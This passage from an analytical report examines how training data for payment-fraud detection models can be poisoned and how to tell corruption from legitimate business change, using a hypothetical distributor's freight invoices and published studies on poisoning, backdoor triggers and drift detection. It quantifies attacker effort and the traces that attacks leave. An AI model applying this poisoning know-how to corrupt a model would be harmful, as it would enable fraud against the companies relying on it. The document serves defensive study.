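$$\tau_j = V(G_{\text{now}}, M_{\text{now}}\text{ with }j\text{ repaired}) - V(G_{\text{now}}, M_{\text{now}})$$

Leest and colleagues ran their main experiments on twelve public benchmark datasets and on data about subscriber churn, taxi trips and loan defaults. The populations differed between the old and new samples, and the researchers added recording faults of known kinds. With missing values in the benchmark datasets, the combined method had an average F1 error of 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting, 0.048 for assuming no change and 0.122 for optimal transport.

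Results were mixed for loan defaults, the only financial risk task among the three named cases. With missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller F1 error than the combined method (0.029 against 0.034), but the combined method had a much smaller accuracy error (0.015 against 0.067). Across all the reported comparisons of repair gain, accounting for the change in population as well as the fault improved the estimates.

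The size of a fault was a poor indicator of its harm. In a twelve-week illustration with the streaming data, a failed join affected many records in one week, but repairing it would have improved performance only slightly. In the last week, refreshing an outdated activity table would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled.

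These results depend on identifying the faults correctly. When Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once, errors grew with the number left unidentified, and they did not test what happens when a team identifies the wrong fault. They also caution that the results may not apply directly to models that retrain continually. The study is not about fraud. It also does not cover label recording, so an accurate estimate for the distributor would not show whether the 400 dismissals were correct.

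### The consolidated freight invoices

If consolidated invoicing caused the change, payments should be fewer and larger from February onwards, but only at the carriers that changed their billing. The distributor's freight payments fell from 3,000 to 2,400 a month, and the share of payments over $10,000 doubled. If the carriers only grouped the same shipments into fewer invoices, the total cost should be unchanged and the average payment 25 percent higher. The amount bands show the number of invoices, not their dollar totals, so the team needs bank totals to check this, and delivery records to allow for any change in the number of shipments. A higher total for the same shipments at the same contract rates could mean overcharging.

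The effect on flags is less obvious because large invoices usually get more of them. Suppose the old model's flag rate rose with the invoice amount, as shown below. To calculate the effect of a changed mix, Zhou and colleagues multiply each band's change in share by the difference between its flag rate and the overall rate, which is 2 percent here.

| Invoice amount | Share before | Share after | Old model's flag rate | Effect on overall flag rate |
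|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 50% | 40% | 1% | +0.10 points |
| $500 to $2,000 | 30% | 30% | 2% | 0 |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | 15% | 20% | 3% | +0.05 points |
| Over $10,000 | 5% | 10% | 9% | +0.35 points |

The drop to 2,400 payments would by itself cut the expected flags from 60 to 48, but the larger invoices raise the expected flag rate from 2 to 2.5 percent, which brings the total back to 60. This fits the record, as flags did not fall in February or March. The new invoices therefore explain none of the fall directly, but they may have contributed to it by changing what the model learned in April.

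To test this, the team can count flags separately for carriers that changed their billing and carriers that did not. Suppose flags fell from 14 in March to 4 in April at the carriers that changed, and from 46 to 16 at the others. The consolidated invoices could readily explain up to 10 of the 40 missing flags. The other 30 disappeared at carriers whose invoices had not changed.

The retrained model may have applied what it learned from the consolidated invoices to every large freight invoice. Suppose the unchanged carriers send 405 invoices a month between $2,000 and $10,000 and 135 above $10,000. At the old rates, these drew about 24 flags. Even if the model stopped flagging all of them, the new invoices would explain at most 34 of the 40 missing flags. Chance could explain the other 6, so this explanation is possible, but it requires an extreme change in the model. It also has little support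 in the training window. Ten of the twelve months came before the change, so the share of freight payments over $10,000 rose only from 5 to 5.7 percent.

A more direct test is to retrain the model without the consolidated invoices and score the April payments again. If the number of flags at the unchanged carriers returns to about 46, those invoices probably caused the drop. If it stays near 16, the cause is elsewhere in the training data or in the retraining itself.

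Fully confirming the billing change would not rule out corruption, because both can happen in the same period. A real change can also make false records harder to notice, since reviewers expect freight payments to look different. If the 400 dismissals were spread evenly over the year, about 333 came before February, so the new invoices cannot have caused those. Contracts and bank statements can confirm what the carriers billed and received, but the dismissals need separate checks of the access logs and the labels.

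## How training data is corrupted and what traces it leaves

Corrupting training data often doesn't require a break-in. The distributor's reviewer, for example, was allowed to dismiss freight alerts, so the access logs would look normal even if the dismissals were dishonest. A person can add ordinary transactions, influence dispositions, or edit stored data. Their access limits what they can do to the model and determines which records will show what they did.

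### What an attacker may want

General degradation makes the model worse at everything. Reviewers get more false alarms and miss more real problems, and the team may stop trusting the model. The decline shows up in overall accuracy once verdicts arrive.

A targeted blind spot stops the model from flagging one vendor or one kind of payment without changing the rest of its behaviour. Suppose 50 of the distributor's 500 monthly flags are real problems, and one carrier accounts for one of them. If the model stops flagging that carrier, the number of real problems it catches each month falls from 50 to 49, which nobody would notice.

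A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever it appears. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kutbi in which a small mark on a few training images created a backdoor in a face-recognition model. The trigger worked almost every time, and accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed. A test on ordinary records will usually miss such a trigger because they don't contain it.

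A vendor who wants inflated invoices paid needs only a blind spot, so that is probably the likeliest aim in accounts payable.

### Adding ordinary transactions

Vendors add records to the data by submitting invoices, employees by submitting expense claims and bank customers by making transfers. They can't change existing records and don't choose the labels, but a payment that nobody questions enters the training window as legitimate.

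Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such additions can move a very simple detector. It keeps the mean $c$ of its $n$ training records and flags any record farther than a radius $r$ from that mean:

$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,\qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } \|x-c\|>r$$

If the detector uses only invoice amount, with a mean of \$1,000 and a radius of \$500, it flags invoices above \$1,500. If the mean then rises by three radii, to \$2,500, invoices of up to \$3,000 pass.

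The detector updates its mean after every record it accepts. Kloft and Laskov assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector and its current mean exactly. The detector flags any record more than $r$ from the mean, so $r$ limits how far each hostile record can move the mean.

Suppose first that every new record is hostile. If the detector gives each new record a fixed weight of $1/n$, each one moves the mean by at most $r/n$. Moving it by $D$ radii therefore takes $nD$ records. If the detector instead remembers everything, the weight of each new record shrinks as the total grows. After $i$ hostile records the shift, in radii, is

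$$D_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k}\le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

so the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ records. For $n=10{,}000$ and $D=3$, that is about 190,900 records, against 30,000 for the fixed window.

Kloft and Laskov prove the fixed-window result for a detector that removes an average record at each update, and prove that it holds on average for one that removes a random record. They argue, without a separate proof, that it also holds for a true sliding window, which removes the oldest record. A sliding window may be even easier to shift, because the first records it removes are legitimate ones that lie behind the moving mean. The same arithmetic gives a shift of about 1.7 radii after the attacker's first $n$ records, instead of 1.

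Unlimited memory adds much less protection when the attacker's target is close. To cause a shift of 0.179 radii, the attacker needs 1,790 hostile records against the fixed window and about 1,960 against unlimited memory.

### When only some of the records are hostile

An attacker rarely supplies every record. Suppose a share $v$ of the updates is hostile, and the mean has already moved $D$ radii from the centre of the honest data. A hostile record pushes it outward by $1/n$ of a radius, and an honest one pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected movement per update is

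$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl[v-(1-v)D\bigr]$$

This is zero when $D=v/(1-v)$, so the shift levels off at that value. With 5 percent hostile records the limit is 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. Reaching three radii would require a hostile share of 75 percent. Retraining in batches, as the distributor does, leads to the same limit at a different speed.

The result assumes that the honest records keep coming from one unchanging distribution, centred where the detector started. It also assumes that the detector goes on accepting them. If the mean moves far enough, some honest records fall outside the radius, and a detector that rejects them loses their pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that stops the updates and restores a safe version when the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The bound on the expected shift then becomes

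$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 5 percent hostile records and a false-alarm limit of 0.5 percent, it is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

A test of the theory used 2,950 recorded web requests and 69 attacks of 20 types. The attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary of normal traffic, so the theory predicts that an attacker would need to control 5.5 to 15.2 percent of the updates. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2 percent, the simulated attacker failed when controlling 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded when controlling 16 percent. In a separate test where the attacker controlled every update, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35 percent of the initial training records to succeed.

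The bound applies differently to payables data than to web traffic, partly because a vendor's share of the data depends on which payments the model compares. A carrier that sends 150 of the distributor's 2,400 monthly freight invoices supplies 0.3 percent of all payments and about 6 percent of freight payments. If the model compares each vendor only with its own history, the carrier supplies all the data in that comparison, and the $v/(1-v)$ limit gives no protection.

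The bound also depends on the detector leaving flagged records out of training. The distributor trains on all its payments, so an invoice far outside the usual range still shifts an unsupervised model unless a reviewer confirms the problem and someone removes the record.

### The conflict with fast adaptation

The properties that slow an attacker also slow a model's response to a legitimate change. Suppose the legitimate records move to a new centre, and the detector accepts all of them into training. If each new record has a fixed weight of 1/10,000, the detector's mean moves 90 percent of the way to the new centre after about 23,000 records. A detector that started with 10,000 records and keeps every record needs 90,000 new ones to move as far. It will adjust even more slowly to the next change, because it now holds 100,000 records.

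In Kloft and Laskov's model, the length of the window affects how fast the mean moves, while the hostile share determines how far it can move. In practice, the window's length can also affect the hostile share. If someone adds 1,000 false payments in one month, those payments make up 2 percent of a one-month window at the distributor but less than 0.2 percent of a 12-month window. If a vendor keeps the hostile share constant all year, a longer window does not reduce it.

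The false-alarm safeguard has a similar drawback. If carriers start sending much larger invoices, the old model may flag many of them, and the safeguard would stop the updates when the model should be learning the new pattern. Someone has to decide whether the change is legitimate before the updates resume.

Slow corruption can also look harmless at each step. Zeng and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which Zhan and colleagues added a few malicious records to artificial two-dimensional data in every round of retraining. The error rate was 0 in the first round, 0.21 percent in the fifth and 0.73 percent in the tenth, but it reached 30 percent by the fifteenth.

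### Missed frauds become training data

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated attacks on six bank-fraud models, whereas the web-traffic study involved no fraud model. The simulated attacker had no access to the labels. If the model missed a fraud, the bank stored the transfer as legitimate and used it in the next retraining. The attacker could then try larger amounts.

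The study used two datasets from the same Italian bank, one with 588,211 transfers from 2012 and 2013 and the other with 475,767 from 2014 and 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but nearly all the frauds were synthetic, with a small number of real ones in the later dataset. Frauds made up about 1 percent of each dataset. The simulated attacker trained a substitute model on the earlier data and used it to predict which frauds the bank's model would miss.

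Each attack targeted 30 customers over two months, and the bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks. Paladini and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of knowledge about the model. With no knowledge, the attacker had only some of the victims' past transfers. With partial knowledge, the attacker also knew the model's features and retraining schedule. With full knowledge, the attacker had an exact copy of the model. The table gives the range of results across six models and three attack strategies, with retraining every two weeks. Each result is an average of three runs.

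| Attacker's knowledge | Customers protected | Amount stolen | Customers protected, with defence | Amount stolen, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54–91% | €41,995–€349,876 | 76–100% | €0–€151,665 |
| Partial | 53–90% | €50,892–€388,342 | 82–100% | €0–€164,229 |
| Full | 0% | €213,026–€1,029,231 | 0% | €64,540–€377,757 |

Paladini and colleagues summarise the first two rows as detection of attacks "between 55% and 91% of the time". These percentages are the share of targeted customers for whom the model caught at least one fraud, after which the bank froze the account. A customer could lose money before that happened. When attackers had limited knowledge, the median detected fraud came between 2.6 and 16.2 days into the attack, depending on the model and strategy.

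The choice of model affected losses more than the attacker's knowledge of the features and the retraining schedule, which did not consistently help the attacker. When the attacker had limited knowledge, losses were largest for logistic regression, support vector machines and a neural network, and much smaller for random forests and a system combining a random forest with an autoencoder. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave similar results overall. The main exception was the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge, as weekly retraining nearly doubled its losses.

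In the limited-knowledge attacks, the reported poisoning rates correspond to about 55 to 114 missed frauds, or 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the bank's transfers, far below the 5.5 to 15.2 percent that Kloft and Laskov calculated for web traffic. One likely reason is that many of the bank models' features summarise a customer's own history, such as the total sent to a recipient in the past 30 days. A few transfers can change those totals greatly, even before the model retrains.

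It is hard to say how much of the loss came from corrupted training, because the attacker's strategies included planned increases in the amounts and none of the experiments compared the results with a model that never trained on the missed frauds. Some of the money would have been lost to simple evasion.

Two other features of the simulation probably made the attack easier. The attacker's substitute model was trained on the same bank's data, which an outsider would struggle to obtain. The simulated customers also never reported fraud, although real bank customers often do. The second assumption is more realistic for accounts payable, because billing fraud takes a long time to discover.

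### The defence and its cost

Paladini and colleagues' defence gives the model examples of such frauds before an attacker does. At each retraining, the bank copies the amounts and times of some genuine transfers and changes details that an attacker finds hard to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the customer's internet connection. It keeps the altered transfers that the current model misses, labels them as fraud and trains the model again.

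When the attacker had limited knowledge, they stole less in almost every test, and sometimes nothing. The exception was the combined random-forest and autoencoder system, where losses rose by 32 percent under one strategy, from €46,622 to €61,491. When the attacker had full knowledge, the model still protected none of the customers, but losses fell by 18 to 84 percent because the attacker found fewer frauds that would escape detection.

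The defence works mainly by blocking the first attempt. Once a fraud had entered the training data, the amount stolen sometimes grew faster from week to week than without the defence, although the total was usually lower.

False alarms rose by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the model. A bank with 1,000 false alarms a week would have about 1,130 to 1,830 afterwards. Under the distributor's fixed review quota, the extra false alarms would displace other flags, including some that mark real problems.

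The defence also assumes the bank starts with clean training data and knows roughly how the attack works. In the same experiments, filtering out unusual training records gave no consistent benefit because the frauds resembled customers' ordinary transfers.

### What added transactions leave behind

Added transactions pass through normal channels, so they have valid timestamps and usually valid approvals, and database logs will show no unauthorised change. The evidence is in the transactions themselves and their order.

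In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the most effective hostile records lie at the very edge of what the detector accepts. If an attacker submitted payments close to that edge, their scores on arrival would cluster just below the flag threshold, and the amounts would rise gradually after each retraining. A team needs to keep those original scores, because the retrained model has learned from the payments and may score them as ordinary.

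The fraudster also has to receive the money. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, the attacker could match a customer's usual amounts and times but had to send the money to a different account. For a payables team, the equivalent evidence is the vendor's bank account, including when it last changed and who approved the change. But a real carrier that inflates its own invoices doesn't need to change its account, so delivery records and contract rates matter more in that case.

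### Influencing dispositions

Reviewers decide which alerts become confirmed problems, and supervisors may be able to overrule them. Others can influence these decisions without touching the system. For example, a vendor can give a reviewer a false but believable explanation, or a manager can press for quick dismissals. These decisions directly affect only models that learn from them.

Confirmed problems are so rare that a few wrong verdicts can remove a large share of a model's examples of them. If, as before, one freight flag in ten is a real problem, the distributor's 720 freight flags in a year include 72 real problems. If 40 of the reviewer's 400 dismissals were wrong, the model would lose 40 of those 72 examples, or 56 percent. Those 40 verdicts would be less than 1 percent of all dispositions and less than 0.01 percent of the payments in the training window.

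In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on insurance-fraud data. They report that randomly changing 5 percent of the labels cut the model's recall, the share of frauds it caught, from 88 to 47 percent. This result is widely repeated, including by Zeng and colleagues.

The effect of a 5 percent label error rate depends on how common fraud is. Zeng and colleagues describe the method as swapping labels between pairs of fraudulent and legitimate records. In a dataset of 10,000 claims with 600 frauds, changing 5 percent of the labels takes 250 swaps. This would remove the fraud label from 42 percent of the frauds, while fewer than 3 percent of the legitimate claims would be mislabeled as fraud. If there were 3,000 frauds, the same 250 swaps would affect only 8 percent of them. The result from one insurance dataset therefore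 does not show what a 5 percent error rate does in general.

Wrong labels can do more damage when someone chooses which labels to change. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Gallagher and colleagues on trading forecasts, in which changing 10 percent of the labels, selected for their effect on profit, increased losses by more than 130 percent. *A comparative analysis of backdoor and label flipping attacks* (2025) found that strategic label changes did more harm than hidden triggers. It tested three models that combine many decision trees and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. AdaBoost fell to 0.62 under strategic label changes, and a random forest kept 0.89 under a hidden trigger. These scores come from different models as well as different attacks, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the attack alone.

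Hidden triggers are also meant to leave overall performance intact, which makes an overall score a poor measure of the harm they can do.

A disposition is normally easy to trace because the system records who gave the verdict and when, often with a note, and the invoice still exists for someone else to review. But if the system stores only the latest verdict, a supervisor's change can erase the original. The system also needs to keep the number of alerts assigned to each reviewer, because without it the distributor can't interpret the 400 dismissals. At a 10 percent problem rate, a reviewer who handled 444 freight alerts would be expected to dismiss about 400. If the reviewer handled only 400 and dismissed them all, chance is not a believable explanation, provided that the system assigned alerts at random.

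Even a complete audit trail shows what the reviewer decided but not why. Messages with a vendor, payments to the reviewer or a sudden change in how long reviews take may help explain a wrong dismissal, but most of that evidence is outside the model's data.

### Editing stored data

Database administrators, data engineers and outside firms that supply or process data may be able to change records after they arrive, as may an intruder who has stolen their passwords. This is the most powerful route, because an attacker can alter amounts, vendor categories, dates and labels, or delete records. The attacker can also create combinations of values that would never pass through normal invoicing, which makes a hidden trigger easier to plant.

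The edits can be small. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Alfeld and colleagues made limited changes to recorded natural-gas prices and produced spikes or dips in the forecast at chosen dates. Each prediction depended on earlier values, so the distortion grew as one prediction fed into the next. These changes altered the input to a fixed model rather than what the model learned, but payables data has a similar weakness because a changed payment in a vendor's history can distort every later average that includes it.

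Zeng and colleagues rank adding whole records as a higher priority than changing labels or features, partly because changing labels or features requires more access to upstream data. That makes sense for attacks by outsiders, but many employees already have this access for their jobs, so the ranking may not hold for a payables team.

Edited training records no longer match other copies of the same data. If someone changes an amount in the training table, the payment system and the bank statement still show the original. If someone changes a label, the training table contains a label that no reviewer entered. Database logs may record who made the change. An edit made long after the payment cleared is harder to explain as normal processing.

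An administrator who can edit the data may also be able to edit its logs. The most useful copies are therefore those the administrator cannot reach, such as bank statements, carriers' own invoices and backups under someone else's control. Companies often delete old backups and logs on a schedule, so if a blind spot is discovered only a year later, the record of the edit may be gone even if the payment records and the model still exist.

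A mismatch does not prove intent, because a recording fault can also cause one. A fault usually affects every record that went through the same step, so a change limited to one vendor is more suspicious if no software fault explains it. A careful attacker could still imitate a fault by also changing unrelated records.

### Evidence from real companies

These findings come from simulations, laboratory experiments and recorded traffic, so they cannot show how often anyone corrupts a financial model in use. *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity* (2025) reports that AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, considers model poisoning a potential vulnerability as insurers use more AI in underwriting, claims and fraud detection. That warning is about exposure, so it is weak evidence of how often corruption happens. A count of known cases could also be too low, since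 successful corruption may go unnoticed or be mistaken for a data fault.

Unintended contamination is much easier to establish than deliberate corruption, because any company that labels unquestioned payments as legitimate will train its model on missed frauds with that label. This can happen even if the fraudster does not know that the company uses a model.

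## Whether the data alone can separate business change from corruption

Suppose the distributor's April training window contains 200 freight invoices over \$10,000 from February and March, all labelled normal. In one case, carriers combined real shipments into larger invoices, and the labels are correct. In the other, an employee and a carrier invented the 200 invoices so that the model would learn to treat large freight payments as ordinary. They used the same vendors, amounts, dates and approvals that real consolidation would have produced, so the two sets of records match in every field.

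A test that uses only these records has the same input in both histories, so it must give the same answer. The freight PSI, for example, is 0.071 either way. Retraining from the same random settings also produces the same model, so the model's scores and explanations don't help. Neither a better algorithm nor an expert who read every line could tell the two histories apart from the file alone.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $D$ is the set of records, $C$ is corruption and $B$ is business change, then

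$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(B)}$$

When both causes are equally likely to produce $D$, the first fraction on the right is 1, so an auditor who thought business change was 50 times as likely as corruption before seeing the records should still think so afterwards.

Most forged data differs from what business change would produce, but a small difference makes corruption only slightly easier to detect. The total variation distance between the two causes is the largest difference, across all sets of possible files, between the probability that corruption produces a file in the set and the probability that business change does. A test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05 and the team accepts false alarms 1 percent of the time, no test can detect corruption more than 6 percent of the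 time.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about hidden triggers in image data. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to label it a cat. Cats in hats are rare but possible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. Some triggers arise without an attacker. A model trained on the ordinary ImageNet collection can mistake other objects for a tennis ball if someone adds a small tennis ball to the picture.

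### Assumptions and outside information that break the tie

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against hidden triggers has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They find four such assumptions in earlier work, each of which can fail. The freight examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records look different from clean ones inside the model | An attacker who knows the defence makes them look alike | False invoices copy real consolidated invoices |
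| The planted pattern has a known form, such as a small change | The attacker uses another form | The pattern is an ordinary carrier with an ordinary range of amounts |
| Corrupted records don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Correctly labelled corrupted records can be consistent with the clean data | The carrier pads the file with real but unnecessary shipments |
| Common patterns are enough for an accurate model | Some rare patterns also matter | Two small carriers bill in an unusual way |

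They propose instead assuming that the planted pattern is the strongest in the data. A pattern is strong if adding one more training record that contains it changes the model's predictions a lot. The assumption makes sense if the attacker wants a reliable trigger. In the freight data, though, the strongest new pattern might well be honest consolidated invoicing, and the method would then remove the records the model most needs.

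Outside information can help distinguish business change from corruption when the data fit both equally well, without assuming what form the attack takes. Suppose carriers can produce a signed delivery record for 95 percent of real invoices but only 10 percent of invented ones. A missing delivery record is then 18 times as likely for an invented invoice as for a real one, even if the two look identical in the payment file. Contracts, access logs and a second reviewer's verdict can help in the same way. Leest and colleagues' method for separating population changes from recording changes also needs outside information about the data pipeline.

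### A detector built to resist corrupted records

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that follows real drift and ignores corruption. They distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, someone inserts separate corrupted records, such as records with wrong labels. A few scattered wrong dismissals would be an example. These records may not cause a drift alarm, but they can slow or exaggerate the model's response to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false records form a coherent pattern, as the 200 invented freight invoices would. They can cause a false alarm and make the model learn the pattern, and they are hard to remove as outliers because they resemble one another.

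The detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network whose units connect only to units in other layers. One layer holds a record's features, a second holds a compressed description of the record, and a third holds its label. The detector works in five steps:

1. It learns to rebuild the features and labels of past records from their compressed descriptions.
2. It rebuilds each new record and measures the error. If the record has features $x_i$ and label values $y_k$, and the rebuilt values are $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_k$, the error is

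$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2+\sum_k (y_k-\tilde{y}_k)^2}$$

3. It averages the errors over a batch of 25 to 100 records, so that one odd record has little effect.
4. It fits a straight line to the averages of recent batches. The slope of the line is the trend. Averages of 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 give a slope of 0.05 per batch.
5. It applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps to forecast another, to the trends from successive batches. If the earlier trend does not help to forecast the later one, the detector signals drift.

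The last step is a little odd because, when nothing is changing, the trend is mostly noise, and noise in one period does not predict noise in the next. Korycki and Krawczyk don't explain why the test would not signal drift in that case.

Two additions protect the network during training. The first limits how far records with unusually large errors can change its weights. The second gives each input a switch and a model of random noise, so the network can ignore values that look corrupted.

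### What Korycki and Krawczyk tested

They used twelve data streams, none of them financial, each with one million to 9.6 million records. Six were artificial, and the other six covered protein structure, laboratory sensors, attacks by networks of hijacked devices, computer intrusion, and two problems in particle physics.

For the instance-based attacks, they gave 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the records a wrong label chosen at random. For the concept-based attacks, they inserted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 artificial patterns of 250 records each. Even 100 patterns amount to only 25,000 records, or about 2.5 percent of the smallest streams.

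They compared the detector with five established ones: EDDM, ECDD, FHDDM, RDDM and WSTD. Each detector triggered updates to the same kind of decision tree. They also repeated the tests with labels for only 5 to 30 percent of the records. The table averages their published robustness scores over the twelve streams and includes WSTD, which had the best average rank among the five.

| Attack | Labels available | New detector | WSTD |
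|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | All | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Concept-based | All | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Instance-based | 5–30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Concept-based | 5–30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The new detector had the best score on all twelve streams in all four settings. Averaged over the tests with full and partial labels, a version with neither addition scored 0.58 against instance-based attacks and 0.35 against concept-based ones. Adding only the limit on weight changes raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.48, and adding only the switches raised them to 0.65 and 0.60. The full detector, with both additions, scored 0.76 and 0.70.

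It is hard to say what these scores mean. Korycki and Krawczyk call the measure Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). If $M_0$ is accuracy on clean data and $M_l$ is accuracy at corruption level $l$, they define it as

$$\mathrm{RLR}_l=\frac{M_0-M_l}{M_0}$$

A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.72 gives 0.20, so a lower value should be better, but their tables treat higher values as better. Their formula for combining the levels also uses weights that add up to 1 and then divides by the number of levels. With five levels the result cannot exceed 0.2, yet the tables contain values as high as 0.95. The table values may show the share of accuracy that the tree kept. The ranking is still believable, because the authors also report that accuracy held up better with the new detector, but the size of the gaps deserves little weight.

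The experiments also don't directly measure how well the detector tells real drift from false drift, because Korycki and Krawczyk measured the decision tree's accuracy rather than how often the detector accepted each kind. Accuracy can improve simply because corrupted records have less influence on the updates.

### When real change is small and corruption is patient

Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes increasingly common over the course of a stream, whereas hostile records are usually a small share and may come and go. These are sensible starting assumptions for a sensor network or an attack from outside. In payables data, however, real drift can easily stay rare or intermittent, and hostile records can easily become common and persistent.

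Suppose a small carrier switches to quarterly billing and sends 12 large invoices at the end of each quarter. They make up 0.5 percent of freight payments in that month and none in the months between. This is a real business change, but under the assumption its small size and periodic timing would suggest an attack. Now suppose another carrier adds five false invoices in the first month, ten in the second, and so on up to 60 in the twelfth. By then the false invoices make up 2.5 percent of freight payments, and their steady growth would be taken as a sign of real change under the same assumption.

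An insider can also corrupt the data at a steady rate. If a reviewer wrongly dismissed freight alerts equally often before and after the detector started, the detector would have learned those dismissals as normal and would find no change.

Fraud is also rare. If 50 of the distributor's 50,000 monthly payments are confirmed problems, a batch of 100 payments contains one only about a tenth of the time. A detector that limits the influence of unusual records may also limit the influence of these, the model's most valuable examples. Korycki and Krawczyk leave the combination of corruption and changing class imbalance to future work.

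They also corrupted the data using fixed procedures. No simulated attacker studied the detector and changed tactics in response, so the results don't show how the detector would perform against an insider who knows how it works.

### Later evidence on drift alarms and corruption

Independent replications of the detector are hard to find, but newer studies have examined how drift detectors behave on partly corrupted data. *Online AutoML* (2026) checked whether alarms from EDDM coincided with corrupted records in data from networks of connected devices. None did when the corruption consisted of wrong labels. When the corruption was noise added to the features at a rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms for an unprotected model coincided with a corrupted record, as did one of two alarms for a model with a defence.

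Only one of the 24 drift alarms fell on a corrupted record, which is some evidence against treating an alarm as a sign of corruption. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an alarm may come some time after the records that caused it. If the rate of 0.4 means that 40 percent of all records were corrupt, chance alone would have put about ten alarms on corrupted records, so one is surprisingly few.

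*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports that attacks that fool a malware classifier don't always fool a drift detector working beside it, and that adding more corrupted records can make an attack less successful. Detectors that compare two windows of data can miss some changes, so an absence of alarms is not strong evidence that the data is clean. Hinder and colleagues prove that these misses depend on the choice of windows rather than on how the detector measures distance.

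### Testing how a model reacts to altered inputs

Another approach is to alter a record slightly and see how much the model's output changes. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues used this in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) to separate unfamiliar but honest records from records that carry a hidden trigger. They assumed that the model had already learned the trigger, so altering enough of the record should destroy the trigger and change the classification, while an honest record should usually keep its classification.

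Their first test used network traffic from ordinary applications and from botnets, networks of hijacked computers. They trained models on data with a trigger in 5 percent of the harmless examples. To represent drift, they left one application or botnet out of training. They then replaced some of the most important features of each test record with values from a random malicious record. They repeated this 100 times for each number of replaced features and measured the percentage change in the model's average output. An output that moves from 4 to −5, for example, has changed by 225 percent.

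With Gmail traffic left out of training and 100 features replaced, the average changes were as follows.

| Type of traffic | Average change in output |
|---|---|
| Contains the hidden trigger | About 225% |
| New to the model (Gmail) | About 150% |
| Familiar and clean | 25–75% |

When they left out traffic from the Tinba botnet instead, the records with the trigger still stood out, so the method could find the trigger. It could not identify the drift, because the Tinba traffic looked much like familiar traffic.

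Yudin and colleagues got the best balance between detections and false alarms with a threshold of about 140 to 160 percent. The average for the honest Gmail traffic falls inside that range, so a filter set there might reject much of that traffic. Percentage changes are also unstable when the original output is near zero.

The second test used 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, with rare malware families left out of training to represent drift. The models were at least 98 percent accurate on familiar apps but no better than guessing on the new families. Records with the trigger again changed most as the researchers replaced more features, followed by the new malware. This supports the general idea, though an error rate would be more useful to an investigator than the order of two curves.

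Methods designed for only one of the two problems did badly when both were present. DUBIOUS, which looks for hidden triggers, caught 96 percent of the records with triggers in the network data, but its overall error rate was 32 percent. When Yudin and colleagues applied it to the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, the error rate rose to 72 percent. CADE, which looks for drift, mixed new malware with corrupted records in the Android data.

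Neither test used financial records or an attacker who tried to defeat the method. The method would also have trouble with a blind spot for one carrier. Suppose the distributor's model gives a \$12,000 invoice from that carrier a low score, and the score jumps when the team substitutes another carrier's name. The jump shows that the model has learned to give the first carrier's invoices lower scores, but it would occur whether the model had learned this from honest invoices or false ones.

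### Fraudsters who respond to the model

Some research uses the term "adversarial drift" for fraudsters adapting to a model, rather than for corruption of its training data. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe attackers who study a deployed model's outputs and then change their own behaviour to get past it. Only the malicious records change, and how they change depends on the model.

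Fraudsters adapt often enough in payments that companies design their systems around it. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) presents a fraud-prevention method from Amazon that is designed for fraudsters who react to the company's past decisions. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system developed at Coinbase for fraudsters who adapt before labels arrive. A language model scores each payment using recent activity as context, and a separate process proposes new rules from confirmed errors. The system detected an emerging burst of fraud in production data. It also had better average results than a regularly retrained conventional model, but the paper reports this advantage only as point estimates, which don't show whether it exceeds chance. Wrong dispositions would probably mislead this system as well, because it learns from confirmed errors.

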